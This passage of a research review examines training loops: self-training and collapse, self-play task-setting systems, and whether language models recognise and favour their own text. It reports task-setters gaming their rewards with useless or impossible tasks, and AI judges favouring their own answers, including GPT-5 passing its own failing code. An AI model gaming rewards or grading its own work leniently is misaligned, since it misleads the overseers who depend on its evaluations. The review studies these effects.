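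In a second experiment by Feng and colleagues, letting a model choose its own training data did help. They trained Llama-2-7B to summarise news using an eighth of a large dataset, then had it summarise all the articles. A new model trained on the summaries to which the first model assigned the highest probability was better than the first. Using a stronger model, Llama-3, to choose the summaries worked no better than choosing them at random.

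Feng and colleagues explain that the articles provided new information, since the first model had trained on only an eighth of them. The model also tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from. So the experiment was not a closed loop, and it doesn't show that a model could keep improving by choosing among its own answers to the same questions.

### Filtering by taste

A filter can also select outputs according to a preference unrelated to accuracy. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks a favourite. If developers train the next generator on these favourites, they train it towards the users' taste. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse the long-term effect of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

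Let r be a score for how much a user likes a picture. If users choose from a very large number of pictures, each round of training multiplies a picture's probability by e^r and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose pictures of sunsets score 1, all others score 0, and sunsets begin as 10 percent of the output. Their share rises to 23 percent after one round, 69 percent after three and 94 percent after five. With only four pictures to choose from, the share still rises, but more slowly.

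Majority voting increases the share of a model's most common answer by the same arithmetic. Ferbach and colleagues show that, as the number of choices approaches infinity, t rounds of such filtering have the same effect as reward training with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model. The selection acts as the reward, so nobody has to calculate one. The average score rises until only the highest-scoring pictures remain.

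Model collapse and reward hacking can combine when a model trains on a selected set of its own outputs. Sampling errors remove rare material at random, and selection also removes whatever the selector scores low. If the model does the selecting, as in self-rewarding training, it can also pass on its biases. Finite sampling then makes it harder to recover material that selection has nearly eliminated.

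Real data limit the drift but do not cancel it. If half of each round's training pictures come from the original collection, the share of sunsets in the example settles at about 34 percent, far below 100 percent but more than three times the original share. Experiments show the same tendency. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator produced more and more aeroplanes because the simulated users preferred them. Adding real pictures brought its output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough when someone deliberately corrupted the selection.

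People can also come to like the model outputs they often see, a case that Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Without outside data, whichever item has an early advantage eventually takes over, so the outcome depends on the starting point. Adding enough outside data makes the system settle in the same state wherever it starts. Because a model's outputs can change people's tastes, human choice is a less independent check than a calculation that tests eigenvalues.

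### Do a model's traits grow stronger?

Developers might also worry that a model's character will become more extreme as later models learn from its text. For example, a slightly flattering model could teach the next one to flatter more. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect with seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone that they call bliss. An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it changes nothing further.

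The researchers trained a model on examples of a trait. They then used its outputs to train a fresh copy of the original model, used that copy's outputs to train another, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

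Traits mostly stayed the same or faded. They grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. In one experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers began with 24 examples but nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle when they began with 26. Larger datasets made traits more stable but did not strengthen them, and with enough data, bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles. A fault in one model could therefore survive in its successors without growing.

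Preference training gave a different result. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to make the latest model's answers more likely and the original model's answers less likely, and they continued training the same model in each cycle. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. The growth mostly stopped when they restarted from the original model in each cycle. Carrying the weights over was not enough by itself, since traits did not grow in this way when the researchers did the same with ordinary fine-tuning.

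This fits Zenil's argument that imitation alone gives training no direction. Preferring the newest answers to the original ones gives it one, and continuing from the latest model lets each step build on the last.

Amplified traits usually made the models less coherent. One superstitious model eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard because a developer would notice such a model and be unlikely to release it. But preference training, which amplified traits most often, reduced coherence less, so the safeguard is weakest where it is most needed. The experiments used fairly small models and at most a few thousand examples per cycle, far less data than is used to train a large model from scratch.

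### What older outputs can add

The writer Gwern argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that developers should often want old model outputs in their training data. He considers the collapse experiments irrelevant to real training, because no developer discards all the real data and trains only on random outputs. Calling them irrelevant is too strong if collapse includes the gradual loss of rare material, but his reasons for valuing old outputs don't depend on that claim.

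Some outputs preserve information that is no longer available elsewhere. OpenAI has deleted the original training data for GPT-3, so GPT-3's text may reflect books that later models never saw. A user may have given an old model private documents and published only the model's output. Old outputs are also part of the historical record, and a new model that can recognize them can treat them with suitable caution.

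People add information when they select or correct an output. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers can add up to 10 bits, because singling out one item among 1,024 takes 10 yes-or-no decisions. A comment that points out a mistake can be more useful than the answer. Gwern concedes that an average, unselected GPT-3 output might be useless to a later model.

His last reason is that outputs can store the results of computation. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so a game played by the chess program Stockfish contains no information that the rules lack. But finding those moves takes a lot of calculation, and a language model trained on Stockfish's games can learn to play fairly well without doing that calculation itself. Zenil agrees that limits on information don't determine how much a learner can gain from computing more. The chess games are valuable because Stockfish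 searched the consequences of each move, under rules that neither program could change. A language model that only rewrote its own opinions about chess would have no such check on its mistakes.

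## When does self-play keep improving a model?

A chess program can learn from its own games because the rules, which it can't change, decide who has won. DeepMind's program AlphaZero began with random moves and trained only on games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, with 5,000 specialised chips producing the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

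### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

One neural network plays both sides. Given a position, it outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v, between −1 and 1, of the result for the side to move. A training cycle has four steps.

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead through possible continuations. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network rates as likely, and that lead to positions with a high predicted result.
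2. The search produces improved move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from these.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves v closer to z and p closer to π. The next games use the updated network.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty for large parameters

Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for a position. If the side to move wins, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and if it loses, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Always predicting a win for the side to move would give an error of 0 on the winner's positions and 4 on the loser's. The average would be about 2, which is higher than the error of 1 from always predicting a draw.

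The second term trains the network to predict, without searching, the moves that the search found. Better predictions then improve the next search.

The difference z − v has the form of a reward prediction error, but AlphaZero uses it only to correct its predictions. It doesn't subtract v from the value of winning, so a win keeps its full value even when AlphaZero predicts it with certainty.

### Cycles and shared blind spots

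Self-play assumes that a version that beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each beats its predecessor, but the fourth is no better than the first.

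*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) describes one remedy: training against a pool of past versions of the model. Against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, every move scores 0 on average, so the model gains nothing by switching.

Self-play should be more reliable in chess and Go than in poker, where players have hidden information. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play in zero-sum games without hidden information provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In poker, it can cycle through strategies and produce ones that are easy to exploit.

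Real programs can fall short of what that proof guarantees. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. This opponent exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring. The attack worked even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move, and one of the researchers learned to use it without a computer's help.

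If both sides misjudge such groups, neither attacks them. The rules determine the winner only in games the program actually plays, so it never gets the losses that would correct the mistake.

### One copy sets tasks and another solves them

Most language tasks have no final position that rules can score, so developers have one copy of a model write tasks and another solve them. They then need a way to decide which answers are right. Three systems from 2025 each use a different method.

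*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model write short Python programs with inputs, then ran them in an interpreter to get the true outputs. The model then had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted some examples. The system discarded programs that crashed, used certain unsafe packages, or gave different outputs on two runs.

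The training started from one trivial program that returned its own input, yet it raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 56.6 to 61.6 percent in programming and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent in mathematics, which the training tasks did not cover. Larger models gained more, with overall increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The labels can't become less accurate as the model changes, because the interpreter computes them. But the interpreter checks only answers, and a Llama version occasionally wrote reasoning that the researchers found concerning.

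*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the interpreter with a majority vote. The task-setter wrote 8,000 maths questions per round, and the solver answered each ten times. The system kept a question only if three to seven answers matched the most common one, which then served as the label.

The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base developed, starting from an average mathematics score of 42.6. Another model, Gemini, judged whether the labels were right.

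| Round | Score, separate setter and solver | Correct labels | Score, one model in both roles | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

In a separate check with GPT-4o as the judge, label accuracy fell from 79 to 69 to 63 percent over three rounds. The questions were getting harder. The solver from the first round got 59 percent of that round's questions right, but only 47 percent of the third round's.

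Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, when 70.6 percent of its labels were right, while the larger model was still improving when 48.8 percent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety also contributes.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-play on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. A separate reward model scored the solver's answers, and the task-setter got more reward when those scores were lower. In some experiments, play degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped.

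To prevent this, the researchers had a fixed copy of the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and usefulness, and added the rating to both players' rewards. They found that training could then continue effectively indefinitely, but published only final results, not scores for each round. The trained model won 40.6 percent of comparisons with the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Equally matched models would each win about a third, because some comparisons end in ties. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing requests from the Alpaca dataset reached 40.9 percent. When self-play followed that training, the win rate rose to 43.1 percent with the quality rating and fell to 40.0 percent without it.

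The "data-free" training still relied on outside judgement, because its reward model had learned from preference data. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's quality limits what the solver can learn.

### What the task-setter earns

A task teaches the solver little if the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail, because every attempt then earns the same reward, and the training algorithm gets zero when it subtracts the average.

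Task-setters therefore usually earn most for tasks that the solver sometimes fails. The formulas for Absolute Zero and R-Zero are

Absolute Zero: 1 − solve rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

R-Zero: 1 − 2 × |share of answers that match the majority − 0.5|

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a system that draws its tasks from documents, uses a third formula. The reward is highest at a solve rate of one half, because the results vary most there. The table applies each formula to eight attempts, leaving out penalties for repetition and bad formatting.

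| Correct attempts (for R-Zero, attempts that match the majority) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe the reward in Absolute Zero as favouring moderate difficulty, but it is highest for tasks that the solver almost always fails. When Liu and colleagues tried three reward formulas in their own system, the average score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own.

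In Language Self-Play, without the quality rating, the setter gets the most reward when the solver fails completely, which can affect the requests it writes. One request after 500 training steps was for an explanation of how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, while one after 1,000 steps was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with a single 12-litre scuba tank.

The setter earns no reward when the solver's success is predictable, much as the brain's dopamine response to a reward shrinks when the reward is predicted. The setter's reward from one kind of task shrinks as the solver masters it, so the setter has to find something new. But the designers took the idea from research on choosing training tasks, not from neuroscience. The solver still earns full reward for a correct answer, however predictable. The setter's reward also depends on measured results, not on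 a prediction from its own command.

SPICE's reward resembles curiosity more closely, and it has a similar weakness. If a task's answer depends on a coin toss and the solver is right half the time, the SPICE formula would keep giving the full reward, just as a television showing random noise keeps rewarding a curious agent.

### Ambiguous and useless tasks

It is easy to write such tasks by accident in Python. A program's output may depend on the order in which Python lists the items in a set, or on how it displays a decimal number. Running each program twice and comparing the outputs catches some of these. A program that printed 0 or 1 at random would still pass half the time, but with ten runs it would pass only once in 512 times.

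In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this filter matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written, with and without the two-run check. They repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. Accuracy before training was about 14 percent in Python and 53 percent in the artificial language.

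| Setter's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python, filtered | Python, unfiltered | Artificial language, filtered | Artificial language, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs | True outputs | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True outputs | Agreement among answers | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Setter's claimed outputs | Agreement among answers | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

In Python, the outcome depended on the filter, whichever reward was used. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than improving the reward. But in the artificial language, a reward based on true outputs kept the model near its starting level even without the filter, which limits that conclusion. Chess is similar, since neither player can create a position where the rules don't define the result.

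The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default when either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails. The table doesn't support the claim about the link between reward and reality, since filtered runs stayed stable when agreement was the reward.

Those stable runs are surprising, because models rewarded for agreement have collapsed on sound mathematical problems. The filtered runs may have stayed stable because they produced few new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of proposals entered the pool, so the solver mostly repeated old tasks. Small, repeated sets of problems also kept training stable in experiments by He and colleagues. The filtered runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they may also have ended before a collapse could occur.

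Small leaks in the filter did damage before ordinary tests revealed it. When 5 percent of the bad programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved. Test accuracy was still 65 percent with a 20 percent leak, but only 0.4 percent with a 40 percent leak. Even with the 40 percent leak, an average over a wider set of tests stayed near its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

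A task can also be valid but useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a model 3,323 mathematical statements to prove and checked its proofs with Lean, a program that accepts only correct proofs. A task-setter wrote easier statements related to the unsolved ones.

A setter whose reward depended only on the solve rate learned to write long statements that joined many claims with "or". Over 80 percent of its statements eventually took this form, compared with less than 10 percent of the original problems. The solver had more tasks it could learn from, but they helped it less with the problems the researchers wanted solved.

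Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a fixed copy of the model that scored each new task for relevance and clarity. The model's judgement therefore influenced which tasks it practised, while Lean still checked its proofs. In the long run, the model would solve an estimated 67.1 percent of problems with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. That difference is small, given that the estimates varied by about 1.1 points. Connecting the new tasks to unsolved problems mattered more. Without either the connection or the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

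### Where new tasks come from

Even a run with sound tasks can stop improving. In Pu and colleagues' filtered Python run with true outputs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly until about step 440, then stopped improving. Loosening the filter did not help, even after 150 stable steps. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

SPICE does this continually. Its task-setter reads one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer from the text, and the solver answers without seeing the document. SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 35.8 to 44.9 percent, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero in the same tests. In another comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 percent with documents and 40.7 without them. The documents supply facts that the model may not know, but the model still extracts the answers, so it can misread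 a text and train on the mistake.

Other successors use checks suited to their tasks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the setter writes an optimisation problem and code that calls specialised software to find the best value. The solver sees only a description in words and has to reconstruct the problem from it. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the setter explores a software environment and writes longer tasks, as well as tests for whether the solver leaves the environment in the right state. These checks are based on real results, but a setter that writes its own checks could write bad ones.

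The setter has to keep learning too. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the setter, the solver soon mastered the kinds of task the setter produced, and progress slowed. The solver also has to keep varying its attempts. With one training algorithm, it became so consistent that it solved each task either every time or never, which left the setter with no reward to learn from.

The Lean system ran for 200 rounds with both parts still learning. Its solver, with 7 billion parameters, eventually solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. Self-play solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it also made about twice as many attempts.

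## Can a language model tell what it produced itself?

An agent has to know which outputs are its own to discount the reward it gives itself. A fly's efference copy provides this information separately from what the fly sees, but a language model has no separate route. It writes a token, adds it to the text so far, and reads the whole text to choose the next one, so its own words come back through the same channel as everyone else's. Chat software marks which turns belong to the model, but developers and some users can write words into the model's turn, a practice called prefilling.

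But besides the words, the model stores internal values called activations as it processes each token, and it can use them later. Just before the model produces a word, these activations reflect which words are likely, so in principle it could compare them with the word that then appears.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

A system has reasons besides reward to keep track of its own outputs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) considers a model that learns to act by predicting what an expert would do. The expert's actions are evidence about the world because they are based on what the expert knows. The model lacks that knowledge, so if it treats its own actions the same way, it will mistake its guesses for evidence.

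In the simplest example, one box holds a prize and another a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model doesn't have this information, so it opens each box half the time. If it opens box 1 and then treats that choice as the expert's, it assigns 100% probability to the prize being there, just as it would have for box 2 if it had opened that one.

Bayes' rule shows where the mistake lies. Let h be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome, and let ∝ mean "is proportional to":

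action as evidence: P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

action as intervention: P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | h, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the agent chose without knowing h. The second line leaves out P(a | h), the probability that an expert who knew h would have chosen a.

The paper also describes five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its choice as evidence, the weight for machine 3 being the best is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight for each other machine is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that machine 3 is the best then rises from 20 percent to 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015) = 33 percent, despite the loss. If the model treats its choice as an intervention,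 the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 7.7 percent.

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief that it is the best, own choice as evidence | Belief that it is the best, own choice as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

The same thing happened in a simulation. In one run, a model that treated its choices as evidence played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. It also settled on a wrong machine in one of the two other runs of this kind. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

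Ortega and colleagues themselves compare the intervention to an efference copy, and mention the hypothesis that such copies are why people can't tickle themselves.

For a language model, the hidden fact is whatever the writer of a text knew or intended. A sentence about a restaurant's menu usually comes from someone who has seen the menu. If a chatbot makes up such a sentence and then processes it like any other text, the sentence counts as evidence that its claim is true. The effect should be larger when the rest of the conversation does less to establish the facts. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation, so they don't show how strongly it affects real chatbots or how much later stages of training help.

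Their remedy is to let the model act during training, ask an expert what they would have done at that point, and train the model towards the expert's answer. Recordings of experts are not enough, because they don't show what an expert would have done after the model chose differently. The model also has to be able to tell who wrote a word, because it must learn to treat the same word differently depending on the writer.

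### Predicting its own behaviour

A model with inside information about itself should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models about answers they would give, such as whether they would continue a number sequence with an odd or even number. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of tasks rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

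The researchers then trained other models on the same facts about the first one. Each model predicted itself better than the others could predict it. Llama 3.1 70B was about 17 percentage points more accurate about itself than GPT-4o was about Llama, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its self-predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, even though this training included no facts about how it now behaved. So the model wasn't just recalling what it had learned about itself.

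The models failed to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help them coordinate with copies of themselves. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an argument by Song and colleagues that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself. On that view, a model's advantage in predicting itself doesn't show that it inspects its own states.

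This objection matters less for damping than it might seem, because a forward model only has to predict accurately, by whatever means. But to recognise its own output, a model must also compare the prediction with the text that arrives.

### Disowning words put in its mouth

The Anthropic experiments tested whether models make that comparison. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

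The model could have worked out that "bread" was not its own word by rereading the conversation and noticing that it did not fit. To test this, the researchers took the pattern of activations that represents bread in the model and added it to the activations from before the forced word. The model then often responded that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for using it. The text had not changed, so rereading alone can't explain the difference. Adding the pattern to the activations from the later question instead did not have a similar effect, so the model must have used its activations from before the word appeared.

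Anthropic calls this introspection, but it also resembles a comparison with an efference copy. The model forms an expectation of what it will say, keeps it, and later checks the text against it. By inserting "bread", the researchers created a false record of what the model had expected to say.

The model's record differs from an efference copy in two ways. First, it is a forecast rather than a copy of a command. The network only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a separate sampling step picks one, so the network receives the chosen token only as input to the next step. It could therefore mistake an unlikely word of its own for someone else's, or accept as its own a likely word that someone else had written. Second, the model's comparison changes its answer to a question about the word without subtracting anything, whereas the fly's subtraction changes the response to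 the movement itself.

The models were unreliable at related tasks. In another experiment, the researchers told the model they might insert a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. None of the released models falsely reported a thought in 100 trials without an insertion. The effect on forced words was also strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. The researchers used only a few prompts, and a model never encounters inserted activations in ordinary use.

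### What the 2026 experiments add

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the start of its answer themselves, using words about haggis. When asked afterwards, the model recognised that someone else had written the beginning. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model gave a probability of between 56 and 99 percent that the beginning was prefilled, across five subject areas. After it, the probability fell below 1 percent in four areas and to 16 percent in the fifth.

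The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when asked. An efference copy, by contrast, takes effect when the sensation arrives.

A second kind of recognition does operate while the model reads. Each of five models was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading those of any other model. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A fair coin toss has an uncertainty, or entropy, of 0.69 nats.)

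Part of the explanation may lie in how surprising each token is. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. The first carries a surprise of 0.11 nats and the second 2.30. If the model picks tokens with those probabilities, the average is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 nats, which is exactly its entropy. So a model reading its own text is, on average, as surprised as it expected to be. Text from elsewhere need not match. G. and Lindsey found that the model's uncertainty then changes roughly as follows:

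relative change in uncertainty = a × (surprise − expected surprise) / expected surprise + b

The constant a is positive, so a surprising token makes the model less confident about what comes next. In chat format, b is clearly negative, so the model becomes more confident even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The formula contains a prediction error, but its effect is unlike damping because words that match the model's predictions make it more confident about what follows.

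The two kinds of recognition seem to be separate. When G. and Lindsey swapped only the part of the activations that tracks surprise and uncertainty, the swap no longer changed the model's judgment about the haggis.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that two large open models often detected that something was odd when a thought was inserted, but failed to identify the thought. Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in up to 54 percent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At a setting where it did well, it also claimed 29 percent of the time to feel that it had hands, and in 16 percent of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than it made either of these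 claims, so some of the ability seems real, but a tendency to say yes accounts for part of the raw rate.

Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a circuit in Gemma3-27B that produces the answer "no" by default but stops doing so when earlier parts of the network detect a disturbance. When the researchers removed the activation direction that produces refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent.

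Detecting odd text would help a model spot words that someone forced into its answer. It would help much less with recognizing whether the model wrote a piece of ordinary text, and ordinary text is what a model reads when it grades its own work.

### Models that recognise their own text tend to prefer it

Language models that recognise their own writing tend to rate it higher, whereas people feel a touch less strongly when they recognise it as their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to compare summaries of news articles, separately for quality and authorship. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 percent. The better a model recognised its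 own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

This pattern doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. They got more direct evidence by labelling the summaries. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the researchers swapped the labels. On the other set, and with Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference. Using other prompts, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because the models chose the answer they considered best.

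A model could prefer its own text because the text is familiar, even if the model doesn't recognize it as its own. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict (it has low perplexity). In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) first measured the bias by comparing GPT-4's choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other answer.

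They then compared judgements of texts with similar perplexity. Most of the models tested chose their own text about as often as they chose other models' text, and most favoured low-perplexity text more than people did. They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. If familiarity is the cause, models rate text more highly when they would have predicted it, whereas the brain weakens the sensation of a touch it predicted.

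Some of a judge's measured preference for its own answers may not be bias. Its answer may be better, or the question may be so hard that the judge can't recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study attributed about 90 percent of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty.

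To remove differences in writing style, Chae and colleagues had ten recent models each choose 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then graded all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Raw scores often seemed to favour a model's own selections, but on average this preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Models rated their own selections about 0.13 points lower for originality, which is the closest result to damping in any of these studies.

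The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own" or from "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own", by an average of 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. Familiarity can't explain this, because the selections were the same under both labels. But familiarity could still explain self-preference for ordinary text, since this experiment had removed the familiar wording.

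Clear criteria do not always remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether code would pass particular tests and compared their verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models, partly because it rarely misjudged other models' code. For most other judges, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may also misunderstand it when judging, and so favour its own code without recognising it or preferring a familiar style. A majority vote among judges from different model families reduced self-preference on another set of tasks but did not eliminate it.

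Hiding the author's name doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias by about 8 percent, whereas in Chae and colleagues' experiment, telling a model that a selection was "your own" raised scores. The two results are hard to compare because a model may not treat its official name as a reference to itself.

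### Would feedback teach a model to recognise itself?

In its first stage of training, a language model predicts text that already exists, so its predictions can't change what comes next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training "consequence-blind". That description is strictly true only if none of the training text comes from the model or its predecessors, but more and more of it does.

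*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* argues that language models will come to represent themselves because their outputs affect the text that later models learn from. People publish what a model writes or act on its advice, and a later model could predict the resulting text better if it represented the system that helped produce it. Live internet access, frequent retraining and similarity between successive models would all strengthen this feedback loop. The essay describes the first step, that outputs affect the world's text, as almost obvious. It expresses moderate confidence that the loop will close and labels the prediction of greater self-awareness speculative.

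*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A language model that interacts with people has to predict what they expect of it, which requires a model of itself. The essay defines an action as a prediction that comes true because the agent makes it. If a person's belief that they will pick up a glass reliably leads them to do so, picking up the glass counts as an action. The author admits that this account lacks a full mathematical model and does not properly cover long-term goals.

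These claims have more argument than evidence behind them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger models often come to recognise that they are generating text, because the text drifts away from what people write. Commenters asked for a reproducible demonstration. One objected that training would penalise a model for announcing that it was a language model unless the training text contained such statements.

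G. and Lindsey's results suggest that a model can learn to recognise its own text without a closed loop. They followed OLMo-3 32B through its training and found no recognition after the first stage. Recognition appeared when the model learned from a fixed set of example answers, at first only within its own turn of a conversation. It spread to text outside that turn with direct preference optimisation on fixed pairs of answers. Neither step required the model to learn from its own outputs. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts came last and strengthened recognition further.

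A model's influence on text is also not enough to show that it knows itself, because much machine-written text comes from other models and a new model differs from its predecessor. Recognising machine-written text in general, which is also the purpose of detectors and watermarks, is easier for a model to learn than recognising its own.

A model that recognised its own text would still need an incentive to give that text less weight. Training might provide one by penalising the model whenever it relied on its own earlier mistakes. Self-rewarding training, however, gives the model an incentive to favour its own text, because a model that can recognise its own answers can give them higher marks.

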